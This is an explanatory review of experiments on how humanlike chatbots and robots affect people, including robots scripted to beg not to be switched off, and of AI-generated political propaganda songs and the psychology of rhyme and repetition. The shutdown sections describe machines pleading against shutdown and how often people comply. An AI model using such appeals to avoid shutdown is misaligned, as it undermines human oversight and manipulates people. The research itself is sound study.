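The 1994 tutoring computer had a few lines of fixed text, while Schimmelpfennig and colleagues used a chatbot that could talk about almost anything. Their six-country experiment tested the effects of making the chatbot more humanlike. The full design had four versions because they varied the chatbot's presentation, such as its name and reply times, separately from its sociability, such as its warmth and follow-up questions.

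Each change alone raised humanlikeness ratings about half as much as the two together. Ratings of intelligence, competence and consciousness did not change significantly. The combined version seemed significantly more humanlike in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not in Egypt, India or Japan.

The rise in messages is hard to interpret because the sociable chatbot asked more questions, which invite replies. It also wrote more, without being told to, which may have led people to write longer answers. The conversations had a nearly fixed duration, so the experiment could not show whether anyone would have stayed longer.

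The result on trust is more solid. The average amounts that people entrusted to the different versions were close enough to rule out a difference of more than 0.2 standard deviations. But the game measured an unusual kind of trust. The chatbot received three times what a person gave it and then decided how much to return, and the instructions said that it would try to maximise its own points. A friendly chat about food gives little reason to expect generosity from such a partner. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine needs to trust its knowledge instead. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that trust did not rise because the human touches had not made the chatbot seem more capable.

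In Brazil, the humanlike design also made people more inclined to use the chatbot again and to see it as a potential friend. In Japan, the version with humanlike presentation but a factual manner made people less inclined to do either. One possible explanation is that Japanese users, who have more experience with humanlike machines, notice sooner when something seems unnatural.

It is too early to explain these differences by culture. The researchers made 108 comparisons, testing three versions against the plainest one on six outcomes in six countries. About five of these would look significant by chance alone. An effect that is significant in Brazil but not in Egypt may be about the same size in both. The researchers present the country results as exploratory, but they conclude that rules for humanlike AI should vary with culture, which goes beyond the evidence. All four did the work at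 Google, which sells chatbots.

The first experiment, in ten countries, offers only indirect evidence on Heyselaar's explanation. People who used AI often rated the chatbot about as humanlike as people who rarely did. If the impression depended on novelty, frequent users should have rated it lower. However, people who find chatbots humanlike may use them more, and a rating of humanlikeness doesn't measure politeness.

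### Do warnings fall flat?

Peter, Riemer and West argue in *The benefits and dangers of anthropomorphic conversational agents* (2025) that calls to resist anthropomorphism "will increasingly fall flat" when the systems themselves have humanlike qualities. According to them, language models now write more persuasively and empathetically than many people, infer a user's traits from text and imitate human conversation convincingly, though they have no real empathy. They call the appeal of these qualities "anthropomorphic seduction". In the University of Sydney's *With AI, instead of super intelligence, we've created super communicators* (2025), Riemer says that chatbots adjust to a user's style and tone, which makes them increasingly difficult to resist.

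People may respond this way because they associate language with a mind. Reinecke, writing for the Uehiro Oxford Institute, points out that infants often treat the ability to communicate as a better sign of an agent than a familiar body. Until recently only people could hold a conversation, so that association may be hard to override. *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* similarly argues that students may miss a chatbot's errors because it seems like a person, and discusses a possible intervention.

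The data support part of the argument. Everyone in the ten-country experiment knew they were talking to an AI, and the chatbot had instructions not to claim human characteristics, but 68% still rated it as somewhat or completely humanlike and 78% as empathetic to some degree.

But it is reasonable to call a chatbot's conversation humanlike, as Peter and colleagues do. It would be a mistake to conclude that the chatbot cares about the user or deserves more trust. The six-country experiment found no rise in trust, so people can evidently find a chatbot more humanlike without relying on it more. A warning might therefore do some good even if people still find the chatbot humanlike.

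That experiment doesn't refute Peter and colleagues either. Every version ran on the same fluent model, so even the plainest one could follow a conversation and answer sensibly. The researchers varied the chatbot's name, warmth and use of emoji, but the seduction argument is mainly about fluency and empathy. They also didn't seek out lonely or frightened people, or have the chatbot try to sell anything.

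The researchers also did not compare people who got a warning with people who did not, which would be the direct test. The video experiment by Chen and colleagues comes closer, but their companion video made people see more feeling in language models, so it doesn't prove that a warning would reduce that impression as effectively. It does make it unlikely that descriptions have no influence.

Peter and colleagues also overstate the case in places. *Evidence shows AI systems are already too much like humans* (Peter, West and Riemer, 2025), a popular version of the argument, calls their work a "comprehensive meta-analysis", but the original paper's abstract describes it as a perspective, an essay that draws on other people's findings. They also write that language models reliably pass the Turing test, but in Jones and Bergen's experiment GPT-4.5 did so only when it had a persona to play.

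Their conclusion is more moderate than their slogan. They want chatbots to disclose that they are AI, but doubt this will be enough, so they also propose testing how humanlike chatbots are and rating them as films are rated. Daley and Johnston, of Western University in Canada, would go further and have developers remove humanlike design. The six-country experiment suggests that this is partly feasible, since the plain version seemed less human, although removing a chatbot's name and emoji does not make it less fluent. *Humanizing Machines* (2025) argues for weighing benefits as well as risks, and criticises researchers for treating anthropomorphism mainly as a hazard.

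Designers can't treat human-likeness as a single quality. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*, an experiment on chatbots that reveal something about themselves, found that the same words could help or hurt depending on how human the chatbot looked.

### Voices, enjoyment and risk

All the chatbots in the ten-country and six-country experiments communicated by text. A voice might have a stronger effect, and Lombard and Xu consider it one of the cues that are sufficient on their own to prompt a social response. *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* (2026), from the University of Kansas, describes a survey of 277 users of assistants such as Siri and Alexa. Those who found their assistant more humanlike enjoyed it more, and those who enjoyed it more saw less security risk and were less inclined to give it up.

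Andrew Chen, one of the researchers, says that human-likeness reduced perceived risk mainly by increasing enjoyment, not directly. His explanation is that users can't inspect what an assistant does with their data, so they judge it by how comfortable they feel. He also found that perceived risk falls at an increasing rate as people feel more comfortable.

Chen's users only have to like the assistant and answer a question about security based on that feeling, much as people can mistake a statement that is easy to process for a true one. This differs from Nass's explanation because users need not apply a social rule to the assistant. They also need not believe that it has a mind.

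The headline on the university's article goes too far, though. The researchers asked people about the assistants they already had, rather than assigning them more or less humanlike ones. People who already like Alexa may rate everything about it highly, including its voice and its security. The survey also covered only users, so it missed people whose worries had kept them from buying an assistant. It measured how risky people thought the assistant was, but not whether they told it more or left its microphone on.

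Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, report broadly similar results from a larger study, in which 1,256 people used a financial adviser program with different degrees of humanlike design. On average, people who found the adviser more humanlike trusted its competence and apparent goodwill more, and saw less risk in following its recommendations. Among people who knew a lot about finance, however, a more humanlike adviser was associated with a greater sense of risk.

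Reani and colleagues controlled the adviser's design, but their analysis starts from how humanlike each person found it. Two people can see the same screen and disagree about that, perhaps because one is more trusting in general. The results are therefore weaker evidence of cause and effect than the size of the experiment suggests. The exception for knowledgeable users is still worth following up, because it suggests that people rely on a friendly manner mostly when they have no better way to judge the advice.

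## Robots that ask not to be switched off

People who are polite to a computer are applying a rule for dealing with other people. No such rule covers switching a machine off, because the act has no equivalent in human conversation and people routinely do it to appliances without hesitation. Several research teams have therefore used the off switch to test whether people treat a robot that moves, talks and pleads differently from an appliance.

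### The robot cat and the dial

*Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007) recreated a scene from the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, where the computer HAL sings ever more slowly as an astronaut disconnects it. The study used the iCat, a 38-centimetre robot cat with motorised eyebrows, eyes, mouth and head. Each participant worked with it for eight minutes on Mastermind, a game of finding a hidden combination of colours. The robot made either good or poor suggestions, and it either asked kindly whether it could make a suggestion or insisted that it was its turn.

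The instructions said that switching the robot off would erase its memory and personality forever. When the experimenter gave the order over a walkie-talkie, the robot began to beg. The off switch was a dial. The robot's speech slowed as the participant turned it and sped up again if the participant turned it back.

All 38 people in the analysis switched the robot off. The table shows how long they took on average. Turning the dial took only a second or two of that time.

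| | Agreeable robot | Disagreeable robot |
|---|---|---|
| Good suggestions | 34.5 seconds | 15.3 seconds |
| Poor suggestions | 17.7 seconds | 11.8 seconds |

Both cleverness and agreeableness made a statistically significant difference, but the 34.5-second figure comes from only eight people. Their times varied so much that the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 15 to 54 seconds. The robot begged in every version, so the experiment can't show what effect the begging had.

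Bartneck and colleagues inferred from the delay that a clever robot seems more alive, but they did not ask participants whether it did. Riddoch and Cross (2021), in *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, call the inference speculative and point out that Bartneck later acknowledged this. The delay was measured from the experimenter's order, so it also includes any time participants spent listening to the robot or answering it. In WGBH's *No Mercy for Robots* (2013), Bartneck recalls participants telling the robot things like "I really have to do it now, I'm sorry!" and then still not doing it.

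### Thirteen people who left the robot on

To test the effect of a robot's plea, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, included a group whose robot did not plead. Their 85 participants, nearly all students in Germany, spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week of activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta.

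For half the participants, the robot was sociable. It told people who chose pizza that it had once eaten one as big as itself, and it said it was looking forward to its birthday. For the others, it was functional and only recorded their answers. A hidden experimenter selected the scripted replies in both versions. Finally, a voice over a loudspeaker told each participant that they could switch the robot off if they wanted to. In about half the sessions, the robot then cried, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared that it would not get bright again.

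Thirteen of the 43 people who heard the plea left the robot on (30%), compared with one of the 42 who did not hear it (2%). The difference is 28 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13 to 42. This is the best evidence that a plea changes what people do, because participants were randomly assigned to hear it or not, and the outcome was an action rather than a rating. However, participants gave up nothing by leaving the robot on, and most of those who heard the plea still switched it off.

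The friendly conversation did not significantly affect the decision. According to Electronics360's *Would You Switch Off a Robot That Begs For Its 'Life'?* (2018), eight of the 13 had met the functional robot and five had met the sociable one.

Those who did switch the robot off took the following times on average. Here the clock started only when the robot had finished speaking.

| | Robot pleaded | Robot stayed silent |
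|---|---|---|
| Sociable robot | 6.2 seconds | 5.1 seconds |
| Functional robot | 14.4 seconds | 4.3 seconds |

Horstmann and colleagues had expected the sociable robot's plea to cause the longest delay, but the functional robot's plea did. They suggest that people who had already heard about the sociable robot's birthday and tastes found its fear of the dark consistent with what they knew, whereas the functional robot's plea was its first personal remark and took time to make sense of. They also suggest that people who like technology were curious what the robot would do next. Affection is a poor explanation, since people liked the functional robot less and the researchers found no sign that liking the robot affected the delay. People who liked the robot more did report more stress afterwards.

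The surprise explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it. The researchers did not measure how surprised people were, or have the functional robot say something equally unexpected but unemotional. The 14.4-second average comes from only about 14 people, and the standard deviation was larger than the average, so a few very long waits could have produced much of the difference. The plea had no detectable effect on how quickly people with strongly negative attitudes to robots switched the robot off.

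### When the experimenter has said to switch it off

The loudspeaker message in the German experiment was ambiguous. When participants were asked whether they had taken it as a request or a free choice, their average answer was close to the middle of the scale. Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024), in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, made the conflict clearer by telling 106 students in Hungary at the start to turn Nao off when they had finished. As each student was about to do so, the robot said, "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark."

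Thirty-five students (33%) did not turn the robot off. Őrsi and colleagues describe this as complying with the robot against a human instruction, but the count includes students who told the experimenter they did not know what to do. Checking with the person in charge is not really obeying the robot. It was also easy to do, since the experimenter was behind a partition in the same room, and anyone who was unsure was told that switching the robot off was safe and would not harm it. The published figures don't separate these students from those who refused outright.

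Every student heard the plea, so the study has no comparison group without it. The German result suggests that few would have left the robot on if it had not pleaded, although the two studies differed in their students, task and instructions.

Őrsi and colleagues were mainly interested in whether people's rank relative to the robot affected how they responded to its request. Some students had worked with the robot as equals, each guiding the other across a board of picture tiles. Others had supervised it, and a third group had only described a route to it. In each group, between 29% and 36% did not turn the robot off. Supervisors turned it off faster when they refused its request and took longer when they went along with it, which suggests that being in charge made the request harder to accept but did not change how many people accepted it.

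Students who reported more tension after the plea were also more likely to leave the robot on, perhaps because discomfort made them give in. But the link is partly built into the tension scale. Two of its four questions asked how unsure students had been about turning the robot off and how hard it had been to choose between the robot and the experimenter. Students who had stopped to ask for help would score high on those questions whether or not they felt tense.

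### What people said about their reasons

Horstmann and colleagues asked the 14 people who left the robot on, including the one who had heard no plea, to explain why. Some gave more than one reason.

| Reason | People |
|---|---|
| Felt sorry for the robot because of its fear | 8 |
| Did not want to act against its will | 6 |
| Had been given a free choice | 3 |
| Wanted to see whether it would go on interacting | 2 |
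| Were afraid of doing something wrong | 2 |
| Were surprised | 1 |

Pity and respect for the robot's wishes were clearly the most common reasons people gave for leaving it on. A 21-year-old man wrote that a good person does not want to put "anything or anyone" in a position to feel fear. Both reasons come from the wording of the plea, which combined a request with an expression of fear. None of these experiments tested whether the request works without the fear, for example by having a robot calmly ask to stay on until it had saved its data.

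Only one person who left the robot on mentioned surprise as a reason. The delays were measured in people who switched it off, so we can learn little from this about why the functional robot's plea caused such a delay. Surprise was common in Hungary, where 47% of students mentioned it in interviews afterwards and 25% mentioned uncertainty. About one in ten dismissed the robot with remarks such as "But it's just a robot."

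Participants may also have been guessing what the experimenter wanted. Riddoch and Cross looked into this with a harsher task. Adults in Glasgow spent about ten minutes with Pepper, a humanoid robot 120 centimetres tall, which asked them about their food preferences for a shopping list. The experimenter then handed them a mallet and told them to hit the robot hard on the head. As soon as they stood up, the experimenter stopped them and asked what they had been thinking. All but three of the 65 people in the analysis had been willing to hit it.

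They gave many reasons for hesitating. Thirty said they had needed time to take in the instruction, 25 worried about the cost of the robot, and 18 were surprised by the mallet, which some had expected to be plastic. Six wondered whether it was a joke, and four whether the experiment was a test of their morals. Thirty-seven said they did not want to hit the robot but thought that doing so was essential to the research.

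Some participants also sympathised with the robot. Thirty-three spoke of it as a social presence or as having a gender, emotions or the ability to feel pain. Only 16 said they felt any connection to it, so people who thought the robot might be hurt were not necessarily attached to it. Nine of those 16 attributed the connection to the shopping-list conversation, which one participant, laughing, called "a conversation about dinner". In that conversation, the robot had only offered two options and repeated the answer.

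Switching a robot off doesn't break it, as hitting it can, so worries about damaging an expensive machine probably matter less in the other experiments. Pepper also made no plea. But the interviews show that a delay of some seconds can't be taken as a measure of pity, which weakens the 2007 result in particular. They weaken the comparison between 13 people and one in Germany much less, because confusion, caution and curiosity about the experiment would also have affected people with a silent robot, unless the plea itself caused them.

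Deference to the experimenter usually leads people to act against the robot. Horstmann and colleagues describe a version of Milgram's obedience experiments in which people gave electric shocks to a robot. Although many felt uncomfortable and showed compassion for the robot, all of them gave the maximum shock, compared with 40% of participants in the corresponding experiment with a human victim.

### A robot arm that collapses

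Nao and the iCat had a face, a voice and a script, so their effects can't be attributed to movement. In *It was Tragic*, Oberlender and Erel (2025) used an industrial robot arm with no face or voice. Forty students in Israel sorted screws for about two minutes while the arm leaned towards them, nodded and appeared to follow what they were doing. The researcher then asked them to press the power switch, supposedly to prevent overheating. For half the students, all the motors cut out at once, as they normally do, and the arm collapsed. For the others, the arm folded itself up slowly before the motors stopped.

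All 40 students described the movement in words that suit a living thing. Of the 20 who saw the arm collapse, 17 used negative words, mostly about death, and one called it "tragic". Of the 20 who saw it fold up, 17 described it neutrally, for example as going to sleep, and three used negative words. Students also rated the folding arm 0.35 to 0.56 points higher than the collapsing one, on a five-point scale, for how likeable, lifelike and intelligent it seemed.

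The switch did the same thing in both groups, so the way the arm moved must have caused the different descriptions. As with Heider and Simmel's triangles, people didn't need a humanlike shape to tell a story about what they saw. Their words are weaker evidence of what they believed, since people also say that a phone has died. Because this movement came only after the student had pressed the switch, the study can't show whether such movement makes people reluctant to press it. The earlier nods and leans may have made students more reluctant, but every student saw them, so there was no group to compare against.

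### Gaze and gesture

A robot's movements could also make what it says more convincing. Ham, Cuijpers and Cabibihan (2015), in *Combining Robotic Persuasive Strategies*, tested this in Singapore by having a Nao robot tell Aesop's fable of the boy who cried wolf, in under three minutes, to two listeners at a time. They copied the robot's movements from film of a professional actor telling the story. Depending on the session, the robot either turned its head to look at each listener in turn or faced a point between them, and either made gestures, such as cupping its hands to shout, or kept its arms still.

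Listeners then rated the lying boy on nine scales from −3 to +3. Ham and colleagues took a lower score, meaning a worse opinion of the boy, as a sign that the story's moral had been more persuasive.

| | Robot looked at listeners | Robot looked between them |
|---|---|---|
| With gestures | 0.07 | 0.95 |
| Without gestures | 0.45 | 0.27 |

On average, listeners thought worse of the boy when the robot looked at them (0.26 against 0.61), and Ham and colleagues conclude that gaze makes a robot more persuasive. But of the four separate scores, only the 0.95, for a robot that waved its arms while looking past everyone, differs significantly from the others. Without gestures, the robot that looked at people did no better than the one that didn't, and a robot with no gaze or gestures did about as well as one with both. Gesturing without looking at people seems to have made the robot less persuasive,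 but the scores don't show that either gaze or gestures makes a robot more persuasive.

The experiment has other weaknesses. Ham and colleagues excluded 16 of the 64 participants for misjudging whether the robot was looking at them, although including them gave the same pattern. Participants gave their ratings only after the story, so nobody knows how much any listener's opinion had changed. Their ratings of the robot itself did not differ significantly between versions. If gaze and gesture affected persuasion, it was apparently not by making the robot seem more alive or likeable.

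The earlier experiments that Ham and colleagues review mostly give more support for gaze. In one, a robot influenced people's decisions more when it moved its eyes or head towards them. In another, listeners remembered a story better if the robot had looked at them more. In a third, gestures helped people remember a message but gaze did not.

Xu, Chen and You (2023), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to a Credible and Socially Present Robot*, pooled experiments on how robots' social cues affect people's sense that someone is there (2,498 participants) and their trust (4,147 participants). Social cues had small effects overall, but facial cues and movement had medium to large ones. In the six-country chatbot experiment, by contrast, a name, warmth and emoji left trust unchanged. A moving face may well have more effect than an emoji. But people who trust a robot more won't necessarily change their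 minds because of it.

*A Systematic Review of Experimental Work on Persuasive Social Robots* (2022) covers 54 papers. The effects of modality, interaction and context were generally consistent, while those of the robot's social character and persuasive strategies were more mixed. The German experiment fits the mixed results on social character, since ten minutes of jokes and personal disclosures did not significantly change how many people left the robot on.

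Attention from a robot can also be unwelcome. In *Social robot persuasiveness based on gaze and proximity*, people watched videos of Nao in a shop, either near or far and either looking at the person or not. They were less keen on the robot when it was both close and looking. They may have found it intrusive, as people may when a salesman stands too near and stares. They saw the robot only on video, so the study can't show how they would react if it stood next to them.

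### In the room or on a screen

*Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?* (Esterwood, Guan and colleagues, 2025) is a meta-analysis of 34 studies that compared a robot in the room with a similar one on a screen or in virtual reality. It found no significant difference in how humanlike the robot seemed, how strongly people felt that someone was there, or how engaged they were. Many researchers have assumed that a robot has more effect when it is physically present.

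This does not prove that the two are equivalent, because only 10 to 12 studies supplied usable figures for each outcome, and most were small. Their results also varied enough to suggest that a body matters in some situations and not in others. Earlier reviews had favoured physical robots. One, a meta-analysis cited by Esterwood and colleagues, found that a physical robot had stronger effects on outcomes researchers could observe directly, but not on what people reported in questionnaires.

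This distinction matters for the off switch because leaving a robot on is an action, while most of the measures that Esterwood and colleagues pooled were ratings. They also did not analyse persuasion. The German, Hungarian and Dutch experiments all used a robot in the room, and none had the same robot plead from a screen. The plea in Germany may therefore have worked mainly through its words, and if so, a machine without a body could plead just as effectively.

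## Political songs made with AI, and what rhyme, melody and repetition do to belief

An AI streamer such as Neuro-sama can chat with viewers between songs, but a song on Spotify plays the same way for every listener and can persuade people only through its words, tune and voice. Music generators such as Suno and Udio now let people with no musical training release political songs with synthetic singers, and some of these songs have reached millions of listeners. Psychologists have tested whether rhyme, repetition and music make words more convincing, though usually one at a time and seldom in political songs.

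### Who makes the songs

In August 2024, "Verknallt in einen Talahon", by Josua Waghubinger, who records as Butterbro, reached number 48 in the German charts. *AI-generated parody song about immigrants storms into German Top 50* (Oltermann and Cole, 2024) describes it as possibly the first song with entirely AI-generated music, vocals and artwork to chart that high in a leading music market. The song combines stereotypes about immigrants with the style of 1960s German pop. "Talahon" is a derogatory word for young men from immigrant families.

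ArtsHub's *How AI music has become a common fixture of far-right hate* describes other songs from about the same time. "Je partira pas", which spread during the 2024 French elections, tells immigrants that they will go home when the far-right leader Jordan Bardella comes to power. People used it as the soundtrack to dances and film of rallies. In Germany, the youth wing of the far-right party AfD made a dance track called "Remigration Hit" and paired it with an AI-generated video of deportations. In November 2025, a Dutch song against asylum centres, credited to JW "Broken Veteran", topped Spotify's worldwide viral chart, as Down reported in *Three AI-generated songs top Spotify and Billboard charts* (2025). The song peaked at number 5 in the Dutch Single Top 100, according to an online encyclopedia entry, *Wij zeggen nee, nee, nee, tegen een AZC*.

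Danny Bones is an AI-generated skinhead who raps about immigration and national decline. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the AI rapper funded by a far-right party* (2026) revealed that the British party Advance UK had paid the Node Project, the anonymous group behind him, for the party's main campaign video in a parliamentary by-election in Manchester. The video used the backing track of one Danny Bones song and a line from another.

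Five months later, Williamson, Childs and Webb (2026), in *Revealed*, named the group's founders as Denver Bamber, a music producer who works mostly with Black British rappers, and Theo Blackledge, an animator. The Advance UK candidate's expenses include £4,000 to Bamber's company for "videos". Bamber says the payment was for separate work and that Danny Bones is an art project, not a campaign operation.

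The most widely seen case comes from Explosive Media, a Tehran outlet. Its videos show Lego-style figures of Donald Trump and others acting out the 2026 war between Iran and the United States to English-language rap. *Explosive Media*, a report by RRM Canada, a government unit that tracks foreign propaganda, concludes that the outlet is probably linked to Saeed Jalili, the Supreme Leader's representative on Iran's top security council.

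In April 2026 a spokesman told the BBC that the team had fewer than ten people. He first denied working for the Iranian government, then admitted that the government was a "customer". By late November one of the makers was again describing the group as independent and saying it earned money by selling and licensing its music, according to Gooya News' *پشت پرده کلیپ‌های لگویی جنگ* (2026).

These songs take little money or skill to make. Reporters at the Bureau made tracks in the style of Danny Bones within minutes. 404 Media's *Iran is winning the AI slop propaganda war* (2026) points out that Lego-themed propaganda is older than AI, but the speed and scale are new. Newell's *How AI Music is Advancing Far Right Narratives in Ireland* (2026) argues that speed also lets makers respond to events and test their messages. Her example is Giddymethat, an AI artist with songs about Irish fuel protests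 and a no-confidence vote.

### Reach is not persuasion

| Songs or videos | Reported reach | Source |
|---|---|---|
| "Verknallt in einen Talahon" | 3.5 million Spotify streams in less than a month | Oltermann and Cole |
| Dutch song against asylum centres | More than 1.5 million streams before its removal | *Wij zeggen nee, nee, nee, tegen een AZC* |
| Danny Bones | More than 500,000 Spotify streams and 4.5 million YouTube views by August 2026 | Williamson and colleagues |
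| Giddymethat | 35,400 monthly Spotify listeners after one month | Newell |
| Explosive Media's Lego-style videos | At least 83 million users in March 2026 | RRM Canada |

These figures show that people played the songs and videos, but not what they thought of them or whether they already agreed with the message. The largest figure is the least certain. RRM Canada gives 83 million as both the number of users and the number of views, although one person can account for many views. It thinks the true number of users was probably nearer 200 million, because platforms kept removing the videos.

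People also share things they dislike or find absurd. The British channel GB News posted one of the Lego videos with a caption calling it propaganda, and the post attracted many views. Others may be curious, or listening from a country where they can't vote. Many of the comments on Giddymethat's songs came from German-speaking regions.

Explosive Media's history can't show what the music contributed. Its earlier videos, in Persian with human presenters, had few viewers. But in March 2026, just after a war had begun, it changed the language, pictures, music and intended audience all at once.

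Anecdotal evidence suggests that someone believed a video. The BBC quotes an American TikTok influencer who told her viewers that the Lego videos had been "shockingly accurate". She credited them with revealing that a mission to rescue a US pilot was really an operation to get uranium, which US officials deny. She may have learned this from the video, but nobody knows what she believed beforehand. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, quotes another American who was surprised to be getting news from Lego videos, which is more evidence of a viewing habit than of a changed opinion.

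Mark Alfano and Michał Klincewicz, who coined "slopaganda" in 2025 for AI-generated propaganda, think it often isn't meant to be believed literally. In Interaksyon's *Slopaganda wars*, they argue that a video of a plastic Trump plotting with a plastic Satan is meant to make viewers associate the two, though nobody takes the scene as fact. They say it works best on distracted people who see such material repeatedly. If they are right, asking viewers whether a claim is true would miss much of the effect. But this is a theory, and they offer no measurements of viewers' feelings.

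Political music has also long brought people together. Helen Young, a researcher quoted by ArtsHub, says that far-right groups use it partly to recruit mild sympathizers and partly to build a community among existing members. A song could do both without changing anyone's factual beliefs.

### Rhyme

A Danny Bones lyric accuses the unnamed people behind globalisation of using "division for their mission". The rhyme may make the line sound truer, though it adds no evidence. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh tested this effect in *The Keats heuristic* (1999), using 30 rhyming sayings that were unfamiliar to students. They wrote two non-rhyming versions of each saying by replacing one of the rhyming words with a synonym. For example, "Woes unite foes" became "Misfortunes unite foes" and "Woes unite enemies".

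Sixty students at an American college each read 10 sayings in their original form and 20 in an altered form. They rated each saying from 1 to 9 on how accurately it described human behaviour and how easy it was to understand.

| Version | Accuracy | Ease of understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with rhyme | 6.38 | 7.06 |
| First rhyming word replaced | 5.15 | 6.83 |
| Second rhyming word replaced | 5.33 | 7.11 |

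The rhyming versions seemed more accurate by a little over one point. The paper does not report the spread of the ratings, so we cannot calculate a reliable Cohen's *d*. When the researchers asked whether rhyming sayings describe people more accurately than others, all 60 students said no, and many looked puzzled by the question.

Some of the altered sayings are clumsy, such as "Great spenders are bad loaners", so students may have rated them lower for awkwardness as well as for the missing rhyme. A follow-up by the same two psychologists, *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000), gives better evidence that poetic form matters. In it, the advantage of rhyming sayings shrank when people were cautioned to distinguish a saying's poetic qualities from its meaning.

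According to the follow-up, people process a rhyme easily and mistake that ease, called processing fluency, for a sign of truth. The 1999 ratings fit this explanation only partly, because students did not find the rhyming versions easier to understand. Perhaps rhyme made the words flow more smoothly without making their meaning clearer.

Independent replications are much harder to find for the rhyme effect than for the repetition effect. The sayings were also vague and new to the students, who had little else to judge them by. A rhyme may have less influence on people with firm views on immigration. But the students were reading quietly and could easily follow a caution that someone dancing to a song or scrolling through videos might not follow.

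### Repetition

A chorus repeats its main line several times, and people replay songs they like. TikTok adds to this repetition by letting any user attach a song to their own clip with one button. Geboers and Bösch (2025) found in *Malicious earworms and useful memes* that songs with hateful lyrics do not qualify for TikTok's personalised feeds. But the songs stay online, and they turn up in searches because people have used them in harmless-looking memes. Someone could therefore hear a political chorus many times without looking for politics.

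People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In the usual experiment, participants read a mix of true and false statements and later judge the truth of a new list that repeats some of them.

The illusory truth effect is the tendency to judge repeated statements as truer than new ones. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Small studies are more likely to be published if they find a large effect, so a plain average can be too high. After correcting for this, Ye and colleagues estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). If ratings follow a bell curve, the average repeated statement would seem truer than about 64% of new ones. An earlier meta-analysis,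 cited in *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, had put the effect at about 0.50.

The corrected effect is small but unusually well supported. It is an average over studies whose results varied widely, depending partly on the type of statement and on what people had to do when they first read it. According to *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect*, researchers have also found the effect with rumours, opinions, moral judgements, fake news and product claims. In *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, Bowes and Fazio (2026) review evidence that it occurs even with highly implausible statements and ones that contradict what people know, and that it can last a month.

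Each further repetition seems to add less than the one before. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, 51 people saw statements up to nine times in one session and rated their truth in another. The average rating was 4.49 for repeated statements and 3.76 for new ones. A logarithmic curve, which flattens out, fit the ratings slightly better than a straight line. On that curve, the first exposure would account for about 30% of the gain from nine exposures, and the last four together for only about 22%. If songs work the same way, the first few choruses matter most. Someone who hears a line 50 times would get about 1.6 times the gain of someone who hears it ten times, although this estimate extends the curve well beyond the nine exposures tested.

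The most common explanation for why repetition makes a statement more believable is again fluency, since a familiar sentence is easier to take in. *Is it all about the feeling?* (Stump, Rummel and Voss, 2021) tested whether the slight good feeling that comes with this ease contributes. The researchers told some participants, falsely, that images flashed too briefly to notice might be affecting their mood. These participants showed a smaller repetition effect, apparently because they could attribute the feeling to the images. In another experiment, the effect was smaller a week after the first reading than ten minutes after it.

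This makes the effect of a tune hard to predict. A catchy melody might make a repeated line feel even more pleasant and easier to process, and therefore truer. But listeners might attribute the pleasure to the melody rather than the words, as Stump's participants attributed it to the images.

Another difficulty is that the lyric "We say no, no, no to an asylum centre" is a demand, which can't be true or false. Repetition may make people more comfortable with the demand, but that differs from making them believe a claim about how many asylum seekers commit crimes.

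### Music behind a speaker

Music could distract people from thinking of counterarguments. *Upbeat tunes make TikTok's expert debunkers more effective* (Barratt, 2024) describes an experiment by Mengyu Li and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin with 873 Americans who were pregnant, breastfeeding or planning to have a baby soon. Participants watched TikTok clips that falsely claimed Covid-19 vaccines cause infertility, and then a video that corrected the claim. The correction came from either a medically trained influencer who presented research or a layperson who described a good experience of being vaccinated during pregnancy, and it had fast music, slow music or none.

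Most of the videos reduced belief in the false claim. In order of effectiveness, the best four were:

1. Expert with fast music
2. Layperson with slow music
3. Expert with slow music
4. Layperson without music

Li and colleagues suggest that people resist an expert who seems to be telling them what to think, and that fast music distracts them from producing objections. This plausibly explains the top result on the list, but simple distraction can't explain the rest. If fast music generally kept people from producing objections, it should also have helped the laypeople, but they did better with slow music or none. Distraction also made strong arguments less persuasive in the 1976 experiments by Petty, Wells and Brock, so it should have weakened the expert's case if that case was strong.

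The match between speaker and music may matter instead. A fast beat might make a doctor seem less like a lecturer, while slow music suits a personal story. The ranking doesn't show how large the differences were. Fast music did not help people remember the information, and nobody sang in these videos either. The experiment shows that music can affect how well a spoken correction works, but not whether the same music would help a false claim.

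### Sung words

*Musical Mnemonics in Cognitively Unimpaired Individuals and Individuals with Alzheimer’s Dementia* (Derks-Dijkman, Schaefer and Kessels, 2023) reviewed 37 studies of the common assumption that setting words to music makes them memorable. Nearly all the studies compared sung with spoken words. In 28 of them, singing helped some aspect of memory, and in the other nine it had no overall benefit. This is a generous standard, since a study with several memory tests needed only one good result to count among the 28. The review also used no formal tool to assess the quality of the studies.

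Two sets of experiments in the review help to explain when singing improves memory. In the first, by Kilgour and colleagues, young adults remembered sung lyrics better than spoken ones (*d* = 0.75). But singing usually takes longer than speaking, and when the researchers matched the speed of the two versions, participants remembered the spoken lyrics better (*d* = 0.81). Part of the benefit of singing may therefore come from giving listeners more time.

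In the second, by Wallace, people remembered a text better when they heard three verses sung to the same melody (a *d* of 1.11). With a single verse, singing made recall worse by a *d* of 0.60. The tune seems to help only after people have learned it, when they can use it to recall how long the next line is and where it pauses. Pop songs with a repeated melody and advertising jingles both meet this condition. In a study of television adverts, people remembered slogans considerably better when the adverts had jingles.

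A person can remember a slogan perfectly and still think it is false. Remembering a chorus could still contribute to belief if replaying it mentally has the same effect as hearing it again, but these studies did not measure whether people believed what they recalled.

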